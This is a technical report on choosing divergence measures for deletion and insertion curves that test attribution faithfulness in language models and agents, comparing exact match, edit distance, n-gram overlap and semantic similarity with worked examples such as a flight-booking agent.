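# Choosing a divergence measure between original and perturbed generated trajectories

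## Deletion and insertion curves, and why a generated sequence needs a divergence measure

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. In image classification, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores form a heat map over the image. For a language model, the parts may be words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt. For an agent, which is a language model that calls tools and acts on the results until it finishes a task, they may also be instructions, earlier messages or tool results. People compute attributions to find out why a model did what it did, such as which passage of a source document caused an error in a summary, or which line of an email led an agent to take the wrong action.

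An attribution is faithful if its ranking of the inputs matches their effect on the model's behaviour. We can't tell whether it is faithful just by looking at the heat map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a correct heat map highlights the road, and a score that rewards overlap with a human-drawn box around the car penalises the map for this. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point with a handwritten 3. The missing strokes on its left side are part of the evidence that it is a 3 and not an 8, but an outline of the digit would not include them.

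Deletion and insertion curves test an attribution by experiment rather than by inspection. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes the inputs that the attribution ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. For an insertion curve, the evaluator starts with no inputs and puts the highest-ranked ones back. If the model is a classifier, the change is a drop in one probability. If the output is a text, a plan or a sequence of actions, the evaluator must first choose a divergence measure, which is a rule that turns the difference between two outputs into one number. In this report, a larger value always means more change.

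### Building the curves for a classifier

Samek and colleagues destroyed the regions of an image one after another, most relevant first, and watched the classifier's score fall. Petsiuk and colleagues later proposed deletion and insertion as a pair. A deletion curve takes five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Sort the regions of the image by their attribution scores, highest first.
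3. Blank out the top region, run the classifier again and note the new probability of the same class.
4. Blank out the next region as well, and carry on until nothing remains.
5. Plot the change in probability against the fraction of the image removed.

The class stays fixed throughout. If the classifier switches from "goldfish" to "orange" halfway, the number on the plot is still about "goldfish".

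An insertion curve starts instead from an image with its content or detail removed. The tester restores the regions in order of attributed importance, again highest first, and records how the probability of the original class rises.

To compare two attributions, one reduces each curve to the area beneath it. Let *K* be the number of input units, *D*ₖ the divergence between the original output and the output after removal of the *k* highest-ranked units, and *D*₀ = 0. For a classifier, *D*ₖ = *p*₀ − *p*ₖ, the probability lost so far. The trapezoid rule then gives

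$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{D_{k-1}+D_k}{2}.$$

Suppose an image has four regions and the classifier gives its class a probability of 0.90. Removing the regions in the order ranked by an attribution lowers the probability to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and finally 0.05. The divergences, measured as the drop from 0.90, are 0, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, and the area under their curve is 0.606. If the ranking is reversed, so that the least important region is removed first, and the probabilities are instead 0.88, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.05, the area falls to 0.211. Both curves start and end at the same height because they both start with the intact image and end with the blank one, so the attribution affects only the path in between.

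From here on, **a larger area under the deletion curve means a more faithful ranking**. For insertion, a smaller area is better, because a good ranking restores the original output early and the divergence falls quickly.

Published results do not all use this sign convention. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability itself, so a low area is good under deletion and a high one is good under insertion. Converting between the two conventions loses nothing on any one input, since their deletion area and the one above add up to *p*₀ (in the example, 0.294 + 0.606 = 0.90). Samek and colleagues use the "area over the perturbation curve", the average of *f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) over all steps and all images, where *f* is the classifier's score. It does not use the trapezoidal rule, but its sign matches the convention here.

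In their experiment, they drew only part of the curve, perturbing the first 100 regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area. They replaced the pixels with random values, repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of randomness, and averaged over 5,040 images per data set. They also drew a curve for a random ordering, which is sensible because removing almost anything from an image does some damage. On one of their three data sets, the heat maps from a simple gradient method did worse than random order.

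The filler used to replace a removed region can affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the tester inserts an oval patch into a plain grey canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges to mislead the model. For deletion they set the pixels to a constant instead, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring would remove very little information. Text has the same problem. A tester can cut a sentence, replace it with a mask token or have a second language model write a neutral substitute, and each option produces a different prompt.

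Whether the two curves carry separate information also depends on that filler. In the four-region example, the insertion curve of the good ranking passes through 0.05, 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, which is the deletion curve of the reversed ranking read backwards. The two must match when both tests use the same filler, because restoring the best *k* units gives the same input as deleting the worst *K* − *k*. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) writes the deletion formula so that the highest-ranked units are removed last, which makes the two areas complementary and one of them redundant. When deletion follows the usual order, most important first, the two tests use different inputs and can disagree.

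In the original comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion and insertion ranked four attribution methods in the same order on both image networks tested, with their own method first. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused heat maps tend to do well under deletion and spread-out ones under insertion. The paper recommends deletion because it probes the model close to the real input, while insertion starts from a black image far from anything in the data. This recommendation favors the paper's own method, which leads on deletion, but the argument about distance seems sound. It also applies to language models. A prompt with nine of its ten sentences removed is unusual input, and the model's response may reflect that more than the sentence that remains.

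### What changes when the model generates a sequence

The area formula does not depend on images or classes. Møller and colleagues allow any function that compares the model's behaviour on the full and the reduced input, and mention the score of the predicted class and the similarity of internal representations as two options. Choosing this function is hard when the output is a trajectory, the whole sequence a model generates in one run, which may consist of tokens, or of actions and the resulting observations.

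A classifier assigns a probability to each answer in a fixed list. A language model instead generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of twenty tokens. There is therefore no single class whose probability can be plotted along the curve. One option is to treat each word as its own class, as Petsiuk and colleagues did for image captions. They took a finished sentence, computed the probability of each word given the image and the preceding words, and obtained one heat map for "horse" and another for "carriage". This works for individual words but leaves open how to score the caption as a whole.

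Many outputs are also equally good. Two summaries can report the same facts with hardly a phrase in common, and two agents can find the same file with different search commands. A classifier that moves probability from "goldfish" to "orange" has changed its answer, while a language model that writes "the flight leaves at nine" instead of "departure is at 9 a.m." has arguably changed nothing. The tester has to decide whether that counts as divergence. Conversely, changing a single digit in a flight number barely alters the text but can ruin a booking.

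Two runs on the same, unperturbed input also differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories from coding agents on a benchmark of real software bugs, with ten runs per task in each configuration. The first differing token typically appeared within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model at its usual settings, its median position was token 5. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token and is in theory deterministic, only moved the median to token 56.

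In one of their cases, two runs of the same model at temperature 0, on the same task, produced 93 identical tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. If someone had deleted a sentence from the prompt between those two runs, they would have attributed the difference to the deletion.

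According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the remaining randomness at temperature 0 comes mainly from the load on the server. The load determines how many requests the machine processes together, this batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounded sums depend on that order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and version of the graphics processors as sources. The differences are tiny, but they determine which token is chosen when two candidates are nearly tied, and every later token depends on that choice.

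The curve's starting value, *D*₀, may therefore no longer be zero. If the tester reruns the model on the intact input and compares the result with the original trajectory, some divergence appears before anything has been removed. The average of this divergence is the self-divergence.

The missing-class problem arose earlier in object detection, where a model outputs labeled boxes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) keeps the deletion and insertion procedure but replaces the class probability with a similarity score between the detection being explained and the detector's output for the partly hidden image. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does the equivalent for text. It calls any function that maps generated text to a real number a "scalarizer" and tries several, including the log-probability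 of the original output and the similarity of sentence embeddings.

Their set-up shows that a number is needed for two purposes. A perturbation-based attribution method needs one to compute its scores, called the explanation target, and the tester needs one to plot on the curve, called the evaluation measure. Both are normally the same class probability for a classifier, but they can differ for a generator.

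### Re-scoring and regeneration

The tester can compute each point on the curve by re-scoring or by regeneration. Re-scoring feeds the model the perturbed input together with the original output and computes the probability of that output, token by token, without generating a new one. Regeneration runs the model again on the perturbed input and compares the new output with the old one. Sequence likelihood relies on re-scoring, and so requires access to the model's token probabilities. Exact match, edit distance, semantic similarity and task success rely on regeneration, because they compare or check outputs the model has produced. For KL divergence, the tester samples trajectories from the original condition and then re-scores them under the perturbed one. Re-scoring avoids sampling noise and takes little compute, but it keeps an agent's recorded observations in place. If the missing input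 would have led the agent to run a different search, the re-scored trajectory still contains the results of the old search. Regeneration allows the agent to run the new search and use its results, but it adds sampling noise. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the two procedures answer different questions, so a report of a deletion curve should always state which one was used.

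### A flight booking with two input units

A small example makes the measures easier to compare. An agent has the task of booking a flight, and its input contains two units of interest, *u*₁ and *u*₂. One can think of *u*₁ as a line about how to carry out the job and of *u*₂ as a line that helps to identify the right flight. The agent behaves as follows:

| Input | Trajectory |
|---|---|
| Intact | search flights, filter by price, book A12, send confirmation |
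| Without *u*₁ | search flights, sort by price, book A12, notify user |
| Without *u*₂ | search flights, filter by price, book A21, send confirmation |
| Without both | search flights, sort by price, book A21, notify user |

A12 is the flight the user wants and A21 is the wrong one. The trajectories list only the agent's actions, not what it reads between them. The runs are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same four actions. No real agent is this consistent, but assuming it separates the effect of the measure from the effect of chance.

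Two attribution methods disagree about this agent. Method A ranks *u*₂ first, and method B ranks *u*₁ first.

With two units a deletion curve has three points: nothing removed, one unit removed, both removed. The outer points are the same for A and B. Write *D*(−*u*₁), *D*(−*u*₂) and *D*(−both) for the divergence between the original trajectory and each of the other three. The trapezoid formula with *K* = 2 and *D*₀ = 0 then gives

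$$A_{\text{del}}(\text{A}) = \frac{D(-u_2)}{2} + \frac{D(-\text{both})}{4}, \qquad A_{\text{del}}(\text{B}) = \frac{D(-u_1)}{2} + \frac{D(-\text{both})}{4}.$$

The last term cancels in the comparison, so method A scores as more faithful if *D*(−*u*₂) is larger than *D*(−*u*₁), method B does if it is smaller, and the two tie if they are equal.

Insertion cannot break a tie here. It starts with both units missing and restores the top-ranked one. Method A restores *u*₂, which leaves *u*₁ missing, so the middle point of its insertion curve is *D*(−*u*₁), and for insertion smaller is better. That is the same condition as before. (With three or more units the two tests can part ways.)

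The result therefore depends on whether sorting instead of filtering and notifying instead of sending a confirmation is a bigger change than booking A21 instead of A12. The first changes two of the four actions, and the second changes a single flight number. The attributions and the agent's behaviour are fixed, and only the divergence measure is left to choose.

### Five families of measure

The candidate measures fall into five families, which differ in what they require from the model, the scale of their values, and how much computation each point on the curve takes.

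The choice of measure often depends first on access to the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues separate models that expose the probabilities of all tokens from models that return only text, as many commercial services normally do. Likelihood and KL divergence can't be used without those probabilities. Measuring task success requires an environment in which the agent can act without doing harm, and a check that can tell a success from a failure. For the flight booking, that would be a mock reservation system with A12 as the correct entry.

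Regenerating agent trajectories takes a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 trajectories used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per run. At that rate, a deletion curve with twenty steps and one run per step would use more than eight million tokens for one attribution on one task.

In the table, 0 stands for no change, and each range follows from the most common form of the measure.

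| Family | Access it needs | Range | Cost of one point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Output text or list of actions | 0 or 1 | One new run; the comparison is practically free |
| Edit distance | Output text or list of actions | 0 to the length of the longer sequence; 0 to 1 after dividing by that length | One new run and a short computation |
| Semantic similarity (as 1 minus the similarity) | Output text, plus a second model that compares meanings | 0 to 2 for cosine similarity of embeddings, in practice usually a narrow part of it | One new run and a pass through the second model |
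| Sequence likelihood and KL divergence | Token probabilities | Loss of log-probability: no upper limit, and negative if the original output becomes more likely; KL divergence: 0 to infinity | Likelihood: one re-scoring pass and no new run; KL divergence: re-scoring of many sampled trajectories |
| Task success (as the loss of success) | An environment and a check of the result | 0 or 1 for a single run if the original succeeded; −1 to 1 for success rates | One new run with all its tool calls, plus the check |

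## Exact match and edit distance

Exact match and edit distance compare two outputs symbol by symbol, without regard to meaning. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same value, but a harmless rewording can register as a larger difference than a serious error.

### What has to match

Exact match is 0 if two outputs are identical and 1 if they differ. In the strictest form, the tester compares the whole trajectory, which shows whether the removal changed anything, even a comma.

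Testers often care only about the conclusion, so they extract the final answer from each output, such as an option letter, a number or a tool name, and compare only those answers. This shows whether the removal changed the model's conclusion, but not whether it changed how the model reached it.

The tester can also record where two outputs first differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) defines this position for two token sequences *y* and *y*′, counting from 0, as

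$$d = \min\{t : y_t \neq y'_t\}.$$

Because the count starts at 0, *d* is also the number of tokens that match before the split. If *L* is the length of the longer sequence, the divergence measure 1 − *d*/*L* measures how early in the run the removed input began to change the output (identical outputs get *d* = *L*). *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) plots a normalised position where a larger value means a later split, so a tester has to reverse that score before using it as a divergence measure.

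The first differing position ignores everything after the split. A run that changes its opening word and then does exactly the same work is still scored as maximally divergent. For agents, the position also varies a lot between models. Mehta (*When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, 2026) ran four agents ten times each on the same 200 questions. Runs of Llama 3.1 70B first took different actions at step 2 in 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

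### Long outputs almost never match

Suppose two sampled runs on the same input agree on each token with probability 0.99, independently of the other tokens. The chance that they agree on all 200 tokens of an answer is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. About 87% of pairs would fail exact match even if the tester had removed nothing. At 500 tokens, the chance of a match is below 1%.

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured this kind of decline without random sampling. They ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 150 arithmetic and science questions, always taking the most probable token. They generated each output twice, once token by token and once with a common speed-up that checks four guessed tokens in a single pass. The two procedures produce the same text in exact arithmetic, but because of rounding, 32% of the outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. This implies agreement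 of about 0.993 per token. If that rate held, fewer than one in a thousand outputs of 1,000 tokens would match. The rate will differ for other models and graphics cards, but the share of matching outputs can only fall as outputs get longer.

A tester who controls the hardware can get repeated runs to match more often. When Khan and Kumar R repeated the token-by-token procedure unchanged, all 60 outputs matched. Higher numerical precision also reduces mismatches. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that over 90% of one model's answers to maths problems differed at some point across configurations at 16-bit precision (bfloat16), compared with 2.2% at 32-bit precision.

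This fixes the start of the deletion curve but not the rest of it. Removing any sentence from a prompt shifts the token probabilities a little, and a long answer probably contains some near-tie that even a small shift will reverse. The effect on the area is easy to calculate. If the output first changes when the tester removes the *m*-th unit, and stays changed, then

$$A_{\text{del}} = 1 - \frac{m - \tfrac{1}{2}}{K}.$$

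For long outputs, *m* is nearly always 1, whichever unit comes first. Every attribution then gets the same area, 1 − 1/(2*K*), so the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

Comparing only the agent's actions shortens the sequences, but this isn't always enough to make repeated runs match. The agents in Mehta's experiment took four to five steps on average, and ten runs on the same question still produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

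### Using a change of answer as the effect

Final answers are much more stable than the text around them. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times at temperature 0 on eight multiple-choice tasks. One task asks for the funniest edit of a band or film name. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave ten identical texts on 0.0% of these questions and ten identical answers on 95.2%. On college maths the two figures were 0.0% and 50.0%, so on hard questions the answer can also change by chance. The models are now old, but Khan and Kumar R found the same gap in 2026. Among 192 pairs of differently worded outputs in which both stated an option letter, the letter differed in only two pairs.

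Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used changes of answer to test attributions. They masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest, let a second language model fill the gaps with natural text, and checked whether the classification had flipped. If not, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A more faithful attribution should flip the classification with fewer masked tokens. The share of tokens masked at the flip is essentially *m*/*K* in the formula above, so ranking methods by it amounts to ranking them by the area under an exact-match deletion curve.

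On sentences from film reviews, with one of the three gap-filling models, an attribution based on gradient size needed 33.5% of the tokens on average. Integrated gradients, a popular and more elaborate method, needed 45.7%, no better than the 44.6% for a random order. On news articles, all the methods and the random order were between 42% and 44%. The 50% limit explains part of this similarity, because an example that never flips is counted as 50%, which brings the averages closer together when flips are rare.

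The same measure can test how much a model depends on its own written reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. This resembles an insertion curve whose units are sentences, except that they are added in the order the model wrote them rather than by importance. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, so answer match is 0 at every cut for the other 68%. When the task was to select a tool, the choice almost never changed.

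Datta and colleagues also found that answers flip briefly and then flip back about three times per reasoning trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. A test that stops at the first flip, as in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's procedure, could count one of these temporary flips as a real change. To avoid this, Datta and colleagues accepted a new answer only once it had held for several steps in a row. The area under a full curve is also less sensitive to a single temporary flip because it averages over every step.

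An answer can stay the same after text is removed even if the model used that text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) asks a model to solve an arithmetic problem with written reasoning, then asks for the number alone, and counts the reasoning as faithful only if the two answers differ. If a model works through an easy problem properly but could also have answered it directly, its reasoning is counted as unfaithful. The samples were also drawn at temperature 0.7, so some answers differ by chance and the reasoning is counted as faithful.

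Answer match also misses changes to the text after the model has settled on an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that, across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the model's trial answer first matches its final one. An instruction that affects only this later text could change about half of the trajectory and still produce a divergence of 0.

The result also depends on how the answer is extracted. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* looks for a number in a box, then for the phrase "the answer is", then for a number after an equals sign at the end of a line, and finally takes the last number in the text. If a perturbed output adds a closing remark with a number in it, the last rule may produce a false change. Some outputs contain nothing to extract, and the tester should decide in advance whether those count as changed. This matters most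 near the end of a deletion curve, where little of the prompt remains and the model may not answer the question.

### Levenshtein distance

Exact match gives the same value whether one action changed or twenty did, while edit distance counts the changes. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

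Let *a* have *n* units and *b* have *m* units, and let *E*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* units of *a* and the first *j* units of *b*. Turning an empty sequence into *j* units takes *j* insertions, so *E*(0, *j*) = *j*, and likewise *E*(*i*, 0) = *i*. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

$$E(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} E(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete } a_i)\\ E(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert } b_j)\\ E(i-1,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or substitute)}\end{cases}$$

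The bracket is 1 if the two units differ and 0 if they are the same. The distance between the full sequences is *E*(*n*, *m*).

Suppose an agent originally searches, filters and books. After the tester removes part of its input, it logs in, searches, sorts and books. The rows below are the original actions and the columns are the new ones:

| | (start) | log in | search | sort | book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
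| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| filter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| book | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives a distance of 2: insert "log in" and replace "filter" with "sort". The normalised form divides by the length of the longer sequence,

$$D_{\text{edit}}(a,b) = \frac{E(n,m)}{\max(n,m)},$$

which here is 2/4 = 0.5. It runs from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

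Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used this normalised distance to compare tool names across 1,140 agent runs, in which six models each ran 19 tasks ten times on identical input. The mean similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, was 0.87, so two runs differed by 0.13 on average with nothing removed. This self-divergence was 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.29 for Llama 3.3 70B. If a deletion changes one tool in four, the resulting distance of 0.25 would be unusual for the first model and ordinary for the second. The runs used temperature 1.0, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the values are dated.

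### Choices that change the value

The tester first has to choose the unit. In the flight booking from the previous section, removing *u*₂ changes "book A12" to "book A21". That is one change in four actions, or 0.25, but two changes in 60 characters, or 0.03. Removing *u*₁ shortens the trajectory by eight characters, so its character distance is at least 8/60, or 0.13. Removing *u*₁ therefore counts twice as much as removing *u*₂ when the units are actions, and at least four times as much when they are characters, only because tool names are long and flight numbers are short. Whole actions are usually the better unit for agents. They also take less computation to compare, since two outputs of 10,000 tokens need a table with 100 million cells and two lists of 30 actions need one with about 900.

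An action consists of a tool and its arguments, and these can depend on different inputs. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancels a reservation. The company's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it calls the cancellation tool, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. A distance that treats the call as one unit counts a wrong reservation number the same as a wrong tool, while one that compares only tool names doesn't count the wrong number at all.

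Yagubyan scored tool names and arguments separately, using edit distance for the names and counting how many arguments two runs shared at each step. Agents with similar tool sequences across runs completed 90.2% of tasks correctly, against 61.2% for those with less similar ones, while agreement on arguments did not predict success. This seems to support giving arguments less weight, although much of the variation in arguments in his tasks was harmless, such as "Alice" instead of "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. A low weight would also hide the changes that do the most damage, such as a different flight number or payment amount.

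Raising the weight of arguments increases the distance only up to a limit. In the flight booking, suppose a wrong tool adds 1 to the distance and a wrong argument adds *w*. Removing *u*₁ changes two tools, which gives a distance of 2. Removing *u*₂ leads to the wrong flight, which gives a distance of *w* up to a maximum of 2. The maximum exists because edit distance uses the sequence of edits with the smallest total, and deleting "book A12" and inserting "book A21" also adds up to 2. To make the wrong flight count as the bigger change, the tester also has to raise the weight of deleting and inserting a booking.

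*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) instead uses a graded cost, giving two actions a distance of 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. Two calls to the same tool with equivalent arguments therefore have a distance of 0. This method requires a second model to judge implication, so the comparison is no longer purely symbolic.

Edit distance differs most from a position-by-position comparison when one trajectory has extra steps. In the worked example above, the new "log in" shifts every later action by one place. Compared by position, all four places differ, although the agent still searched and booked. Levenshtein distance counts the insertion once and aligns the remaining actions. Yagubyan's argument score matches steps by number, so an early extra call can lower the score at every later step.

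Dividing by length puts long and short tasks on the same scale, but it makes the same error count for less in a longer run. The same wrong booking adds 0.25 to the distance in a run of four actions and 0.025 in a run of forty. The perturbed run can also change the denominator. If an agent repeats its original four actions but adds sixteen failed attempts in between, the distance is 16/20, or 0.8. If it instead takes four entirely different actions, the distance is 4/4, or 1, although the raw count is only a quarter as large. A tester comparing removals within a single task can also report the raw count to show whether length is driving the result.

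### N-gram overlap and dynamic time warping

Measures from machine translation and summarisation compare short runs of words, called n-grams, instead of aligning whole sequences. BLEU computes the share of the new text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, usually for lengths one to four, then takes the geometric mean of these shares and penalises texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE usually computes the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the new text. Subtracting either score from 1 gives a divergence.

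N-grams tolerate a reordering of whole sentences better than edit distance does, but they also handle paraphrase poorly. If "the flight leaves at nine" becomes "the flight leaves at ten", the shares of matching n-grams of one to four words are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their geometric mean, the BLEU score, is 0.67, so the divergence is 0.33. The correct paraphrase "departure is at 9 a.m." shares only the word "at" with the original. No two-word sequence matches, so BLEU is 0 and the divergence is 1, three times as large as for the wrong time. Edit distance in words does even worse here, with 0.2 for the wrong time and 1 for the paraphrase.

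Continuous actions need a different kind of alignment. A robot arm that repeats a movement never passes through exactly the same coordinates twice, so every unit would count as a substitution. Dynamic time warping replaces the test for equality with a physical distance and lets one point match several points in the other sequence. For two paths *x* and *y*,

$$W(i,j) = \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert + \min\{W(i-1,j),\; W(i,j-1),\; W(i-1,j-1)\},$$

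starting from *W*(0, 0) = 0, with all other values in the first row and column set to infinity. If an arm moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and the perturbed run pauses at the start, giving 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, the warped distance is 0. That is right if only the path matters. If the removed input was an instruction to slow down near people, the measure ignores precisely the change that the tester is looking for.

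### The flight booking under each measure

Removing *u*₁ changes two of the four actions, removing *u*₂ changes one, and removing both changes three. Edit distance on whole actions is therefore 2/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Method A, which ranks *u*₂ first, gets an area of 0.31, and method B, which ranks *u*₁ first, gets 0.44. A larger area counts as more faithful, so B ranks above A under edit distance.

| Measure | *D*(−*u*₁) | *D*(−*u*₂) | *D*(−both) | Area for A | Area for B |
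|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, whole trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exact match, flight booked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exact match, last action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First differing action | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Edit distance, whole actions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Edit distance, tool names only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Exact match on the whole trajectory can't distinguish the two methods. Exact match on the final answer can, but the result depends on what the tester counts as the final answer. A wins clearly if it is the flight the agent booked, but B wins by the same margin if it is the agent's last action, because "send confirmation" became "notify user". The definition of exact match doesn't specify which field to compare, so the tester should choose one before looking at any curves.

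### A deletion test on agents

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, used a surface measure to find out whether agents need their earlier reasoning. A language model marked passages that looked superfluous, such as repeated plans. The researchers deleted these passages from the context of an agent built on Kimi-K3 and let it choose its next action 16 times, then did the same with the intact context. They compared any two actions *a* and *b* by the sets of tokens they contain, *T*(*a*) and *T*(*b*), using the Jaccard distance

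$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|T(a)\cap T(b)|}{|T(a)\cup T(b)|}.$$

The table gives the share of turns in which the deletion significantly shifted the choice of the next action:

| Tasks | Marked passages deleted | All earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| General tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 10.5% | 37.9% |

The significance threshold was 5%, so about one turn in twenty would pass it by chance. The 3.0% for software bugs is therefore not evidence that the marked passages mattered in any particular turn, while the 10.5% for general tool use suggests that some of them did. Deleting all the reasoning had a clear effect on both sets of tasks, so the measure can detect a change.

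The design avoids the problem with long outputs because it compares one action at a time, so small differences don't accumulate over a whole run. But token sets ignore order, so a command that copies file A over file B has the same tokens as one that copies B over A, and the distance between them is 0. When the agent called no tool, Zeng and colleagues compared its written reply instead, where rewording alone counts as a change.

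### When surface measures are appropriate

Surface measures work well when a change in symbols changes the meaning, as it does for identifiers, file paths, amounts of money, tool names and moves from a fixed list. This is only partly true of code. One wrong character in a function name can break a program, but renaming a variable throughout changes many tokens without changing the program's behaviour.

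Exact match and edit distance work badly on free text. In Yagubyan's runs, fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. String matching can also fail on short answers. Mehta used a lenient rule that ignored capitals and accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it, but the rule still rejected "Pasek and Paul" where the reference was "Pasek & Paul". Among the hard questions on which an agent behaved consistently but was marked wrong, about 30% were mismatches of this kind.

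Some of these errors disappear if the tester first cleans the outputs, for example by putting dates into one format, ignoring capitals where the tool ignores them and sorting arguments by name. Search queries can't be cleaned this way because the same request can be worded in too many ways. Datta and colleagues therefore compared tool names by exact match, but treated two search queries as the same if a separate model placed their meanings close enough together.

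## Embedding and semantic similarity

Semantic measures all use a second model to compare what two outputs mean, so a paraphrase should score close to the original.

### From two texts to one number

Let *y*⁰ be the original output and *y* the output after the tester has removed part of the input. The simplest measure uses an embedding model, or encoder, which turns a text into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Developers train encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together. The tester encodes both outputs as *e*(*y*⁰) and *e*(*y*) and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which gives the divergence

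$$D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{e(y^0)\cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(y^0)\rVert\,\lVert e(y)\rVert}.$$

The cosine distance between the embeddings of two outputs is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction. The encoder's training determines which texts get similar vectors, and these can include texts that share a topic but contradict each other.

BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole texts. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "book" gets one vector in "book a flight" and another in "read a book". Let *u*ᵢ be the vectors of the original output and *v*ⱼ those of the new one, all scaled to length 1. BERTScore pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities:

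$$R = \frac{1}{|y^0|}\sum_i \max_j\, u_i\cdot v_j,\qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i\, u_i\cdot v_j,\qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The divergence is 1 − *F*. *R* falls when the new output leaves something out, and *P* falls when it adds something. Two outputs count as the same if every token in one has a close counterpart somewhere in the other.

BARTScore uses an auxiliary model that writes one text from another, such as a summariser. In the version that Monteiro Paes and colleagues use, this model reads the new output, and the score is the average log-probability it gives to the *ℓ* tokens of the original:

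$$S(y) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log q(y^0_t \mid y^0_{<t},\, y).$$

Here *q* is the auxiliary model's probability. The score *S*(*y*) is below 0 even if *y* is an exact copy of *y*⁰, because the auxiliary model still gives other texts some probability. The tester should therefore use *S*(*y*⁰) − *S*(*y*) as the divergence. Two outputs count as the same if the auxiliary model gives the original the same probability whether it is conditioned on the new text or on the original. A missing fact lowers the score because the auxiliary model has to predict it without finding it in *y*, while an extra sentence lowers it only slightly.

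Entailment measures use a natural language inference model to estimate the probability *p* that one text implies another. The score is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and its negative is a divergence. The score depends on which text is tested for implying the other. For example, the original output "the flight leaves at nine from gate 4" implies the new output "the flight leaves at nine", so *p* might be 0.98 and the log-odds 3.9, and the missing gate has no effect on the score. In the other direction, *p* might be 0.02. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two probabilities, here 0.14, which gives log-odds of −1.8. When both directions are used, two outputs count as the same only if each implies the other.

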